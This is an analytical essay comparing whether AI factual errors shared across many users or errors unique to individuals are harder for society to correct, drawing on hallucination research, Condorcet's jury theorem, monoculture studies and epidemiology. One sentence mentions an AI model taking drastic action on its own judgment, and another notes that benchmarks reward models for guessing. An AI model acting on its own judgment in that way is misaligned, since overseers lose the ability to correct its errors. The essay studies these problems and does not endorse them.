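# Shared and Individual AI Errors: Which Are Harder for Society to Correct?

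## Shared errors, individual errors and how societies correct them

AI systems that answer questions, such as chatbots and the automatic summaries above search results, sometimes give many users the same false answer and sometimes give each user a different one. Suppose a million people ask about a common painkiller and the system gives all of them the same wrong maximum dose. Now suppose they ask a million different questions and each receives a false answer that nobody else receives, such as a wrong birthday for a local politician or the title of a book that does not exist. Either way, a million people may end up with a false belief. The shared error leaves only one falsehood to refute, but users who compare answers will hear it confirmed. A second opinion might expose an individual error at once, though each correction helps at most one person. Teachers, fact-checkers, online communities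 and AI developers all do some of this correcting, and it isn't obvious which kind of error is harder for them.

Numbers of this size are realistic. For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The searches came from a benchmark of short factual questions, so the error rate in everyday searching is probably not 9 percent. At Google's traffic, even a far lower rate would produce many wrong answers every hour. But we can't tell from an error rate whether the people who got a wrong answer all got the same one.

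### What counts as an AI error

An AI error is an answer from an AI system that contradicts the best available evidence. This standard comes from research on misinformation. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) applies it to AI "hallucinations", outputs that look plausible but contain inaccurate or invented information. In one of Shao's examples, from February 2025, an AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

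Shao argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation. Researchers usually explain human misinformation by bias, motivated reasoning or an intent to deceive, but a language model has no such intent. Its falsehoods come from gaps in the training data, an opaque training process and filters that miss subtle mistakes. They also lack an identifiable author with an agenda, which Shao suggests may make people less likely to challenge them. The lack of an author matters most for correction, since a fact-checker normally starts from a claim that somebody made in public. The argument is conceptual, though, and Shao says the persuasive power of hallucinations still needs testing.

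Shao borrows a distinction between supply, or how messages come about, and demand, or how people interpret and react to them. Developers can act on supply by changing the model, while schools, fact-checkers and communities mostly act on demand. Shao concedes that the two overlap, because a vague or contradictory prompt makes a false answer more likely, so the user partly causes the error. Shao also calls hallucinations structurally inevitable, which may be too strong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces their persistence partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing, and developers could change those tests.

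### Three patterns

An individual error is a false answer that one user or very few users receive. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their statistical explanation is that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from the rest of its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Individual errors should therefore cluster on obscure facts.

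An inherited misconception is a common false belief that a model learns from human writing and repeats to many users. One example would be a model repeating the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Kalai and colleagues note that large training datasets contain many factual errors, which models may replicate, and that later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

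Other shared errors are model-made, meaning that they come from the models themselves and were never a common human belief. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The right answer is 1, as almost any literate person can see. The model processes text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter, which probably contributes to the mistake. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. The story about microscopic bees also belongs in this group. A human wrote it, but hardly anyone believed it before a model treated it as true.

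Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make a similar division in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of a protein on one try and a wrong one on the next. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from both consistent errors that a model learned from bad data and systematic failures of reasoning.

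The line between shared and individual errors is blurry. If a million users asked a chatbot for the same person's birthday and it guessed each time, thousands would get each wrong date by chance, because there are only 366 possible dates. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who gets a wrong answer gets the same one. A single case also isn't enough to tell whether an error is shared. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the dispute ended in a legal ruling against the airline, but one customer's transcript can't show what the chatbot told other customers.

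### Where errors become correlated

Error correlation is how much one user or model being wrong raises the chance that another is wrong in the same way. It can arise in four places, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

An error is shared most narrowly when one model repeats it across its answers to the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if fifteen further samples all have the same meaning as the model's first choice. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made markedly fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

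Users of one model word their prompts differently and bring different earlier conversations with them, so an error that looks stable in the laboratory may not appear for all of them. Still, they all draw on the same model. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks the model to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, because its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic also warns that errors can repeat across conversations in ways that may be "harder to correct". The warning is about a model that takes drastic action on its own judgment, and Anthropic gives no measurements to support it, but the reasoning also applies to factual answers.

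Different models can also share errors. Researchers use the term "monoculture" for cases where many people or institutions rely on one model, or on models that behave alike. They disagree about how alike the models are. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of one model's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of a second model, whereas *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on what the researcher assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions are compared. Models will fail together on hard questions even if they have nothing else in common, so researchers have to decide whether to count those failures as excessive agreement.

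Finally, a model can share errors with its checker, the person or AI that tries to find and correct them. A teacher who holds a common misconception won't correct it in a student's AI-assisted essay, and an AI checker may have the same blind spot as the model it checks. Tan and colleagues found that error detectors did better on self-consistent errors when they also used a second model's internal signals. The gains tended to be largest when the second model was bigger and came from another family.

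### Bias, noise and the noise audit

Statistics offers a compact way to write the difference between shared and individual error. Take a question with a numerical answer, and let eᵢ be the amount by which the answer given to user i misses the truth. Then

eᵢ = b + nᵢ

where b is the average error, common to all users, and nᵢ is what is particular to user i. The common part is the bias. The spread of the nᵢ is the noise. Squaring the right-hand side gives b² + 2bnᵢ + nᵢ². The nᵢ average to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes when one averages over all users, and what remains is

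mean squared error = bias² + noise²

with noise measured as the standard deviation of the nᵢ. Say a river is 100 kilometres long. If every user reads 110, the bias is 10, the noise is zero and the mean squared error is 100. If half the users read 110 and the other half 90, the bias is zero, the noise is 10 and the mean squared error is again 100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important when he spoke to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. By this measure the two rivers are equally bad. But users who pooled their answers would recover the true length in the second case and would stay 10 kilometres out in the first.

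*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), uses a shooting range to explain the difference. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, another team's cluster just as tightly away from it, and a third team's scatter all around. From behind the targets, where the bull's-eye doesn't show, the scattered team is still easy to spot, but the accurate team and the biased one look the same.

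A noise audit can show that something is wrong with employees' judgments even if nobody knows the correct answer. An organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise judgment, and compares the results. In Kahneman's best-known example, executives at an insurance company expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found a difference of about 55 percent. If all the underwriters had charged double the correct premium, the audit would have missed the error because their judgments would have agreed.

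The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed is in effect a noise audit of a language model. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.79 at picking out wrong answers across thirty combinations of models and tasks. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, and Tan and colleagues measured this failure. For one Llama model answering science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on self-consistent errors. The theory predicts this failure, because a noise audit measures only how much answers vary and so misses errors that stay the same.

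Whether an error counts as bias or scatter, however, depends on whose answers are compared. If all the users of one model read that the river is 110 kilometres long, they will find no disagreement. If they compare answers with users of a second model that says 95, the first model's bias shows up as scatter. A wider comparison can expose an error that a narrow one hides, provided the added sources don't share it. Inherited misconceptions are harder to expose this way because the people one might ask often believe them too.

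The equation fits numbers better than words. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, extended it to multiple-choice questions and coding tasks by sampling at least thirty answers per question and computing what share of a model's error is variance. In all the frontier models they tested, the share rose as the models reasoned longer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a flaw in the multiple-choice measure, which counts all of the error as variance whenever the most common answer is right. Suppose 60 percent of a million users get the right option and 40 percent get one particular wrong option. The measure then gives a variance share of 100 percent, even though 400,000 people hold the same false belief, which for society is a shared error. The rising share therefore does not by itself show that errors on long tasks are mostly individual.

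### How many people one question misleads

For true-or-false questions, it is easier to count the people misled. Suppose N = 1,000,000 users all ask a system the same question, drawn at random from a large set, and each user has a probability p = 0.01 of receiving a false answer. The expected number of people misled is Np = 10,000. Correlation between users' errors does not change this expected number, but it greatly affects how far the actual number will be from it on a particular question.

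Write r for the correlation between any two users' chances of being wrong. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1 − p), and of N(N − 1) covariances, each r·p(1 − p). Together they come to

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

and the standard deviation is the square root of this.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number misled |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,000 |
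| 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| 0.68 | about 82,000 |
| 1 | about 99,500 |

With independent errors, practically every question misleads between 9,700 and 10,300 people. With perfect correlation, one question in 100 misleads all million people and the other 99 mislead no one. The table also shows that even a correlation of r = 0.0001, which few studies could distinguish from zero, makes the spread ten times as wide as it is with independent errors.

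Real values can be far higher. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the table's 0.68 for separate runs of one model on fifty forecasting questions. At that value, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent sources. The models in that paper were wrong about three times in ten rather than once in a hundred, so the 82,000 only indicates an order of magnitude.

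This calculation measures whether users are wrong together, but not whether they are wrong in the same way. If a model does not know a birthday, nearly everyone who asks will get a false date, so r is close to 1 even though the dates differ. A newspaper could correct them all by printing the true date once, as with a shared error, but any two users could also discover the problem by comparing their answers, as with individual errors. Studies that report only the correlation in whether users' answers are right or wrong can't distinguish this case from one in which everybody repeats the same falsehood.

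### Five steps of correction

Correcting an error takes up to five steps: someone notices that an answer may be false, someone establishes the truth, someone publishes a correction, the correction reaches the people the answer misled, and the developer, or whoever controls the source, repairs the source so that it stops producing the error. These steps need not happen in this order, and a developer can repair the source silently, without earlier users ever learning that they were wrong.

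Correction can be uneven, as a case from January 2026 shows. The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading information about the normal range of liver tests, ignoring factors such as age and sex. Comparing the summary with a friend's would have given a reader little reason for suspicion, and most readers lack the medical knowledge needed to check it. Publishing the findings did not by itself reach patients who had already read a summary. Google then removed the summaries for two questions, one on liver blood tests and one on liver function tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still bring up a summary, as IBTimes UK reported in *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026).

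"Harder to correct" can therefore mean that fewer of the people already misled ever learn the truth, or that the source goes on misleading new people. Repair affects the second. For the first, suppose each of the other four steps succeeds half the time. If a million people each have a different error, each error must pass all four steps separately, so about one in sixteen people, or 62,500, learn the truth. If a million people share one error, the first three steps happen once for everybody. They have a one-in-eight chance of all succeeding, in which case the correction reaches half a million people. The expected number is again 62,500, but seven times out of eight the correction reaches nobody.

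If shared and individual errors have the same odds of being corrected, neither pattern is harder to correct on average, although the individual errors would need up to a million separate investigations and the shared error only one. The odds are unlikely to be equal, however. When a million people read the same false answer, it is more likely that at least one of them knows it is wrong, but their agreement gives each of them less reason to check.

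## The case that shared errors are harder to correct

People who think shared errors are harder to correct argue that societies find mistakes when two people who formed their beliefs separately notice that they disagree, and at least one of them checks. Suppose a patient wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together and asks four friends, each of whom has a 30 percent chance of making the same mistake. If the friends' mistakes are independent, all four will agree with the patient less than 1 percent of the time. But if the patient and the friends all asked the same chatbot and it gave them the same false answer, all four will confirm the patient's mistake.

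The argument draws on voting theory, hiring models and epidemiology. Most of that work is about jurors, job applicants or hospital patients, so some of it applies to false beliefs better than the rest.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a formal reason for trusting a majority. His theorem covers a question with two possible answers and an odd number of people, each with the same probability p, above one half, of answering correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78 percent of the time in a group of three and 92 percent of the time in a group of eleven.

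Both conditions matter for AI errors. When p is below one half, larger groups do worse. If only 40 percent of people know that an inherited misconception is false, a majority of eleven people will get it right about 25 percent of the time. Without independence, adding people doesn't help. If eleven people repeat one source that is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is also right 70 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if each were independently right 70 percent of the time.

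Partly correlated errors can make a group's majority vote less accurate than one of its members. Suppose three sources are each right 70 percent of the time, but their errors come in pairs. On 45 percent of questions, exactly two of the three are wrong, with each pair equally likely, and on the rest all three are right. Each source is then wrong on 30 percent of questions, but the majority is wrong on 45 percent. *Bridging Dependence* makes the general point that correlated errors can erode or reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

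### The effective number of sources

How much evidence do several correlated sources provide? Say n sources each estimate a quantity, every estimate has error variance σ², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

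m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2. As more sources are added, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation.

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.25 |
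| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 1.25 |

At r = 0.2, then, a million users provide no more information than five independent people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula to estimate that nine AI judges provided as much information as about two independent ones.

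The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a correlated majority is right. For five sources that are each right 70 percent of the time, the estimate is about 84 percent with independent errors, 77 percent at r = 0.2 and 68 percent at r = 0.8, which is roughly what one source achieves alone. The approximation fails for the three sources whose errors come in pairs. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.29, so the formula counts them as equivalent to 1.9 independent sources, but their majority is right less often than any one of them.

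### What users see when sources agree

Users who ask several AI systems see only the answers, not how correlated the errors are. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what such a user can infer. If K advisers are independent and each is right with probability p, a unanimous panel is right with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ]

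Suppose five independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that their answer is right is 98.6 percent. If the five are copies of one another, the chance is only 70 percent. The user sees five matching answers either way, and would be overconfident to trust the copies as much as independent advisers.

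Good independent sources also disagree often. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in 61 percent of cases. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and too little can be a warning sign. Five independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time would be unanimous on about 17 percent of questions, so a user who found them unanimous on nearly all questions might suspect that they share a source. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit". They caution that easy questions and differences in accuracy between advisers also produce agreement, so an analyst has to adjust for both before attributing the agreement to dependence. An analyst could then use a dissent deficit to notice that errors may be shared, without knowing the right answer to any question.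 But this takes many questions and some statistics, so a user who asks a few chatbots one question can't do it.

### Why everyone may adopt the same source

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) explain why people may not protect independence even if it is valuable. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate algorithm. The two human evaluators err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

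Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. If both firms use it, the one that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice. In many standard models of ranking errors, that firm would do better to have a human rank the remaining candidates independently, because the human may rank highly someone the algorithm undervalued. So at equal accuracy, a firm prefers not to use the same algorithm as its rival. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where its extra accuracy exactly offsets the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either method. Both firms are already worse off at that point than if neither had the algorithm, because a rival with a better ranking is more likely to have taken the best candidate first. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, even though both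 would hire better people on average if they both kept using human evaluators.

This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can slow everybody down because each driver has a reason to take it. The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms' combined result is about 4 percent worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit drops only from 0.552 to 0.551. A loss isn't inevitable, either. Under one well-known model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect beyond its accuracy, and for some pools of candidates a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that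 monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The loss is harder to correct because it is small. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the harm can persist at a low level without any shock that would draw attention to it. A firm that compared the algorithm with its own evaluator would correctly conclude that the algorithm was more accurate. To detect the harm, the firm would have to compare a market that shares the algorithm with one that doesn't, and it can usually observe only one market.

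### When every source fails the same person

A second body of work looks at the people being judged. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular people or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their main example is a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. They note that HireVue, which sells hiring tools, had 700 corporate customers in 2021, including more than 30 percent of the Fortune 100.

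Their measure divides the observed rate at which everyone fails a person by the rate one would expect from independent failures:

H = P(all decision-makers fail the person) / product of their separate failure rates

Suppose two screening systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 1 percent of qualified applicants would be rejected by both. If 5 percent are rejected by both, H is 5, and if the systems reject exactly the same people, H is 10. Each system's error rate is 10 percent in all three cases, so auditing one system at a time would miss the difference.

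Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared ingredients cause this by training models to predict things such as employment and health insurance from US census records. In one condition the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each learned from a separate sample of the same size. Sharing the records usually made the models more likely to fail the same individuals but barely changed their error rates. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only groups could have missed most of it.

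Sharing a model gave less consistent results. In a test on photographs of celebrities, some classifiers started from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, while others learned only from the celebrity photographs. The classifiers built without CLIP were more homogeneous, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. They suspect that these classifiers all picked up quirks of the one small dataset, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid them. A common base model therefore doesn't guarantee common errors, and separately built models can share errors if they learned from the same narrow source.

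Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two causes of shared failure that call for different remedies. Sometimes a learning algorithm fails because of random choices it made during training, and retraining it on the same data may produce a model that gets the case right. In other cases the data never contained the necessary information. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a rare but qualified group, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group about 37 percent of the time, and any number of models trained on that sample may all reject its members. Raising the sample to 7,000 cuts the risk of missing the group to about 0.1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no amount of retraining can substitute for the extra data.

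Bommasani and colleagues expect shared failures to be hard to find and fix, even when they are detectable in principle, for several reasons. Companies rarely disclose which data or models they build on, so outsiders may not know where to look. Finding individuals whom every system fails requires linking their records across companies, which privacy rules may forbid. And no single company causes the whole problem or can always fix it alone, so each may leave it to the others. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a later study of commercial systems by the same research group. The study found that when one company's model improved, the benefit went mainly to people whom other models already classified correctly, so people whom every model had misclassified were likely to remain misclassified by all of them.

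### From jobs to beliefs

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, the loss arises because only one firm can hire the best candidate, so the second firm has to choose somebody else. Beliefs don't have this limit, since any number of people can believe the same true statement. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that readers become worse informed when they all adopt a more accurate chatbot. If the readers never share information with each other, they become better informed.

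A similar conflict between individual and group does appear once people pool their answers. If eleven people are each right 70 percent of the time, independently, and settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, the group is right 92 percent of the time. Suppose they then gain access to a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time. Each person gains by relying on it, and the first to switch even improves the vote. But once six of them have switched, the chatbot's answer always wins, and the group is right only 80 percent of the time. The people who switched are better informed, but the group has lost much of its ability to overrule a mistake. How much this matters depends on whether people pool or compare answers at all, which experiments with crowds and classrooms can test.

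Outcome homogenization applies more directly to factual errors. A reader who gets a false answer from every source is like an applicant who is rejected everywhere, and H measures how much more often this happens than it would if the sources were independent. Cohen and colleagues say that several tries may amount to little more than one for job applicants, and the same may be true for readers who consult several sources. Factual answers are also easier to score than hiring decisions, because people dispute what makes a candidate good. The moral argument applies less well, because Bommasani and colleagues object mainly to shutting people out of work, education or credit altogether, and a false belief about the length of a river doesn't do that.

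The hiring measure is in one respect too optimistic when applied to beliefs. An applicant needs only one offer, so one employer that judges correctly is enough. But a reader who gets one right answer and four matching wrong ones still has to work out which to believe, and may well side with the four. The right answer helps only if it prompts the reader to check, or if someone else checks.

### Rose's problem of universal exposure

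Epidemiologists face a similar problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause of disease, the usual studies will fail to detect it. Those studies compare sick people with healthy ones, or exposed people with unexposed ones. When everyone has the same exposure, they pick up only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that researchers would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer in a population where everyone had smoked the same amount. In the mountainous parts of Britain, nearly everybody drank soft water, and local death rates from heart disease showed no relation to it. Researchers saw a possible link only when they included the rest of the country, where the water varied more.

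Rose was writing about disease, so his argument applies to AI only by analogy. Suppose everyone in a country used the same AI system and it gave everyone the same misleading advice about antibiotics. Researchers who surveyed the country might find that people who believed the advice differed from those who didn't in schooling or trust in doctors. Those traits would explain who was susceptible, but the researchers couldn't identify the AI system as a cause from this comparison because both groups used it. To see its influence, they would need data on people who used another system or none, or records from before the system appeared.

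The analogy is limited because people can often show that an AI answer is false by checking a map or a medical reference book, whereas epidemiologists often can't tell whether an exposure does harm without an unexposed group. Rose's problem therefore applies more to tracing where a belief came from than to finding out whether it is true. The problem is also weaker as long as people use different systems or can still consult sources that predate AI. It would be most serious if those sources fell out of use or their editors began to copy AI answers.

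### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject much of the case against monoculture. Raghavan helped start the debate as an author of the 2021 hiring model. The paper compares monoculture with polyculture, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms.

They first dispute the claim that monoculture excludes people. With a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work with or without monoculture. Under monoculture, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top remaining candidate at the second. With three equally placed candidates and two jobs, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out whether the firms share a random ranking or use two separate ones.

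This is a good reply about jobs, but it depends on scarcity, and there is no fixed number of true beliefs. Suppose five sources are each wrong on one question in ten. A reader who consults all five will get only wrong answers on 10 percent of questions if the sources share their errors, and on 0.001 percent if their errors are independent. Beliefs are more like film awards than jobs in this respect, and Hedden and Raghavan use awards to acknowledge the general point. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people, although Hedden and Raghavan expect juries to differ anyway to keep their audiences.

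Their next objection does apply to beliefs. Critics often compare monoculture with an idealised polyculture whose members err independently, but members of real polycultures share errors too. Human hiring managers share biases, for example in favour of attractive candidates and against people with foreign accents, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. People without AI would also share false beliefs, so the fair comparison is between the correlation that AI produces and the correlation that would exist without it. If friends, teachers and newspapers already repeat one another's mistakes, switching to a common chatbot reduces independence less than the Condorcet theorem suggests.

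Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can keep the benefits of many algorithms by averaging them. They tested this with a simulated market of 1,000 candidates whose true quality followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Firms saw each candidate's quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture all firms saw the same noisy score, and under polyculture each saw its own. Under a third system, "ensemble" monoculture, all firms used the average of the scores that the polyculture firms would have seen. Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, firms hired the best candidates under the ensemble, nearly as good ones under polyculture, and somewhat worse ones under ordinary monoculture. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

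The reason is that averaging cancels noise. With 25 firms, the noise in the average falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and every firm benefits from all 25 estimates. But the simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible when critics assume it. If every pair of firms had errors with a correlation of r, averaging could never bring the noise below 0.5 × √r. That limit is 0.22 at r = 0.2, still a large improvement, but 0.45 at r = 0.8, where averaging would achieve almost nothing. Correlation would weaken polyculture too, so the ensemble might still outperform it, but both would perform more like ordinary monoculture.

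Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble in hiring. Its builder would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining AI answers is easier, since a program can put one question to several chatbots in seconds. But the chatbots' correlated errors would remain, and a single combined answer would hide any disagreement among the chatbots from the user unless the program displayed it.

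### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan largely developed the objection to monoculture that they find perhaps the most compelling. A shared algorithm may stop trying a good option that did badly at first, and so never learn that it is good. They model this with a "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. Each player sees earlier results and picks the machine with the best record so far. If the best machine has an unlucky start, players may abandon it permanently. Under monoculture all players rely on one record, whereas under polyculture they form groups with separate records, which makes it less likely that every group abandons the best machine.

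In simulations with two machines and 1,000 turns, society identified the better machine more often when there were more separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that monoculture is more likely to fail whenever the number of turns is large enough. They then simulated hiring with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, where no two firms could hire the same person in the same round. This rule forces firms to try lower-ranked candidates, yet firms in a polyculture still hired better people than firms in an ordinary monoculture and left fewer candidates misjudged. Firms using an ensemble that pooled everyone's initial information hired better people than either, and were about as good as those in a polyculture at identifying the best candidates.

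Hedden and Raghavan think the danger is smaller in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some results that they don't expect to be the best, and some users ignore recommendations or enjoy taking risks. Both produce information for everybody else. Still, the theorem assumes that any number of people can choose the same option, and Hedden and Raghavan say that where this is true, it gives a strong reason to favour polyculture. Advice from chatbots often meets this assumption. Millions of people with back pain can try the same exercise, for example. If a shared assistant wrongly dismisses a better one, few people will try it and produce the evidence that would correct the assistant. The model fits isolated facts less well. Someone who is wrong about a person's birthday usually gets no feedback from acting on that belief, so a wider range of behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

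Market incentives may also correct shared errors in hiring better than shared errors in belief. A firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks benefits by hiring them, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that this limits how bad monoculture can become. A reader who spends an hour checking a chatbot's answer does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to other people who received the same answer. Journalists and rival AI companies have more to gain from exposing a shared error, but they first have to suspect that one exists.

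Monoculture may have an advantage once someone suspects an error. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that it could make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate, because every hiring outcome traces back to one algorithm's ranking. Under polyculture, an investigator would have to separate the effects of many rankings and of the order in which the firms hired.

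## The case that individual errors are harder to correct

Hedden and Raghavan remark that discrimination may be easier to trace to one algorithm than to many, and a similar point applies to false answers. If a chatbot gives everybody the same wrong dose, one pharmacist can spot the mistake and one newspaper can correct it for all its readers. An individual error appears in a private conversation that nobody else will read, so no fact-checker sees it and no second victim makes the first complaint more credible. Published collections of AI errors probably underrepresent such mistakes, because journalists prefer errors that they can reproduce.

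### What outsiders can't recover

Outsiders often can't find out what an AI system told a particular person. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Metaxa and Engler (2026) attribute this to AI systems being dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

"Dynamic" means that the answers change. Some of the change is random. A chatbot that searches the web may also answer differently when a web page changes, and developers can adjust a model or its standing instructions without announcing it. A person who asks whether they can vote in their state's primary may get a different answer than they would have a month earlier. A journalist who hears about a wrong answer in October may therefore get a correct one when repeating the question in November.

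Most AI answers leave no public record. Google's AI Overviews vanish when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT conversations if the user isn't logged in. Subscribers may have a history of their chats, but the provider controls it. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed models through the election season as it happened. If nobody asked the models a particular question at the time, researchers can't recover the answer now.

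"Embedded" means the model is only one part of a larger product. Filters may alter or block what the user types, and a phone may run a smaller model than a website does. Two services that advertise the same model can answer the same question differently, so a researcher who tests the model directly may not see what the user saw.

Finally, answers are "personalized". Since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to store details about users, such as their job or location, and use them in later conversations. Most of its main competitors have added similar features. Suppose a chatbot has stored that a user lives in Ohio and keeps giving her Ohio's voting rules after she moves to Michigan. Nobody else could reproduce the mistake from their own account. Metaxa and Engler also cite evidence that models give less accurate answers to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.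 Testers who are fluent and well educated could miss those errors.

Doctors may be unable to find out what an AI told a patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors had no record of the conversation and wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Other users may well have received similar answers, so this may have been a shared error, but the doctors couldn't tell without seeing his conversation and other people's.

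Metaxa and Engler estimate from preliminary work that researchers should give a model the same prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. This is enough to learn what the model usually answers, but not to reliably find rare mistakes. An error that appears in one answer in 1,000 would turn up in 25 repeats only about 2.5 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 repeats of one question in one wording to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once.

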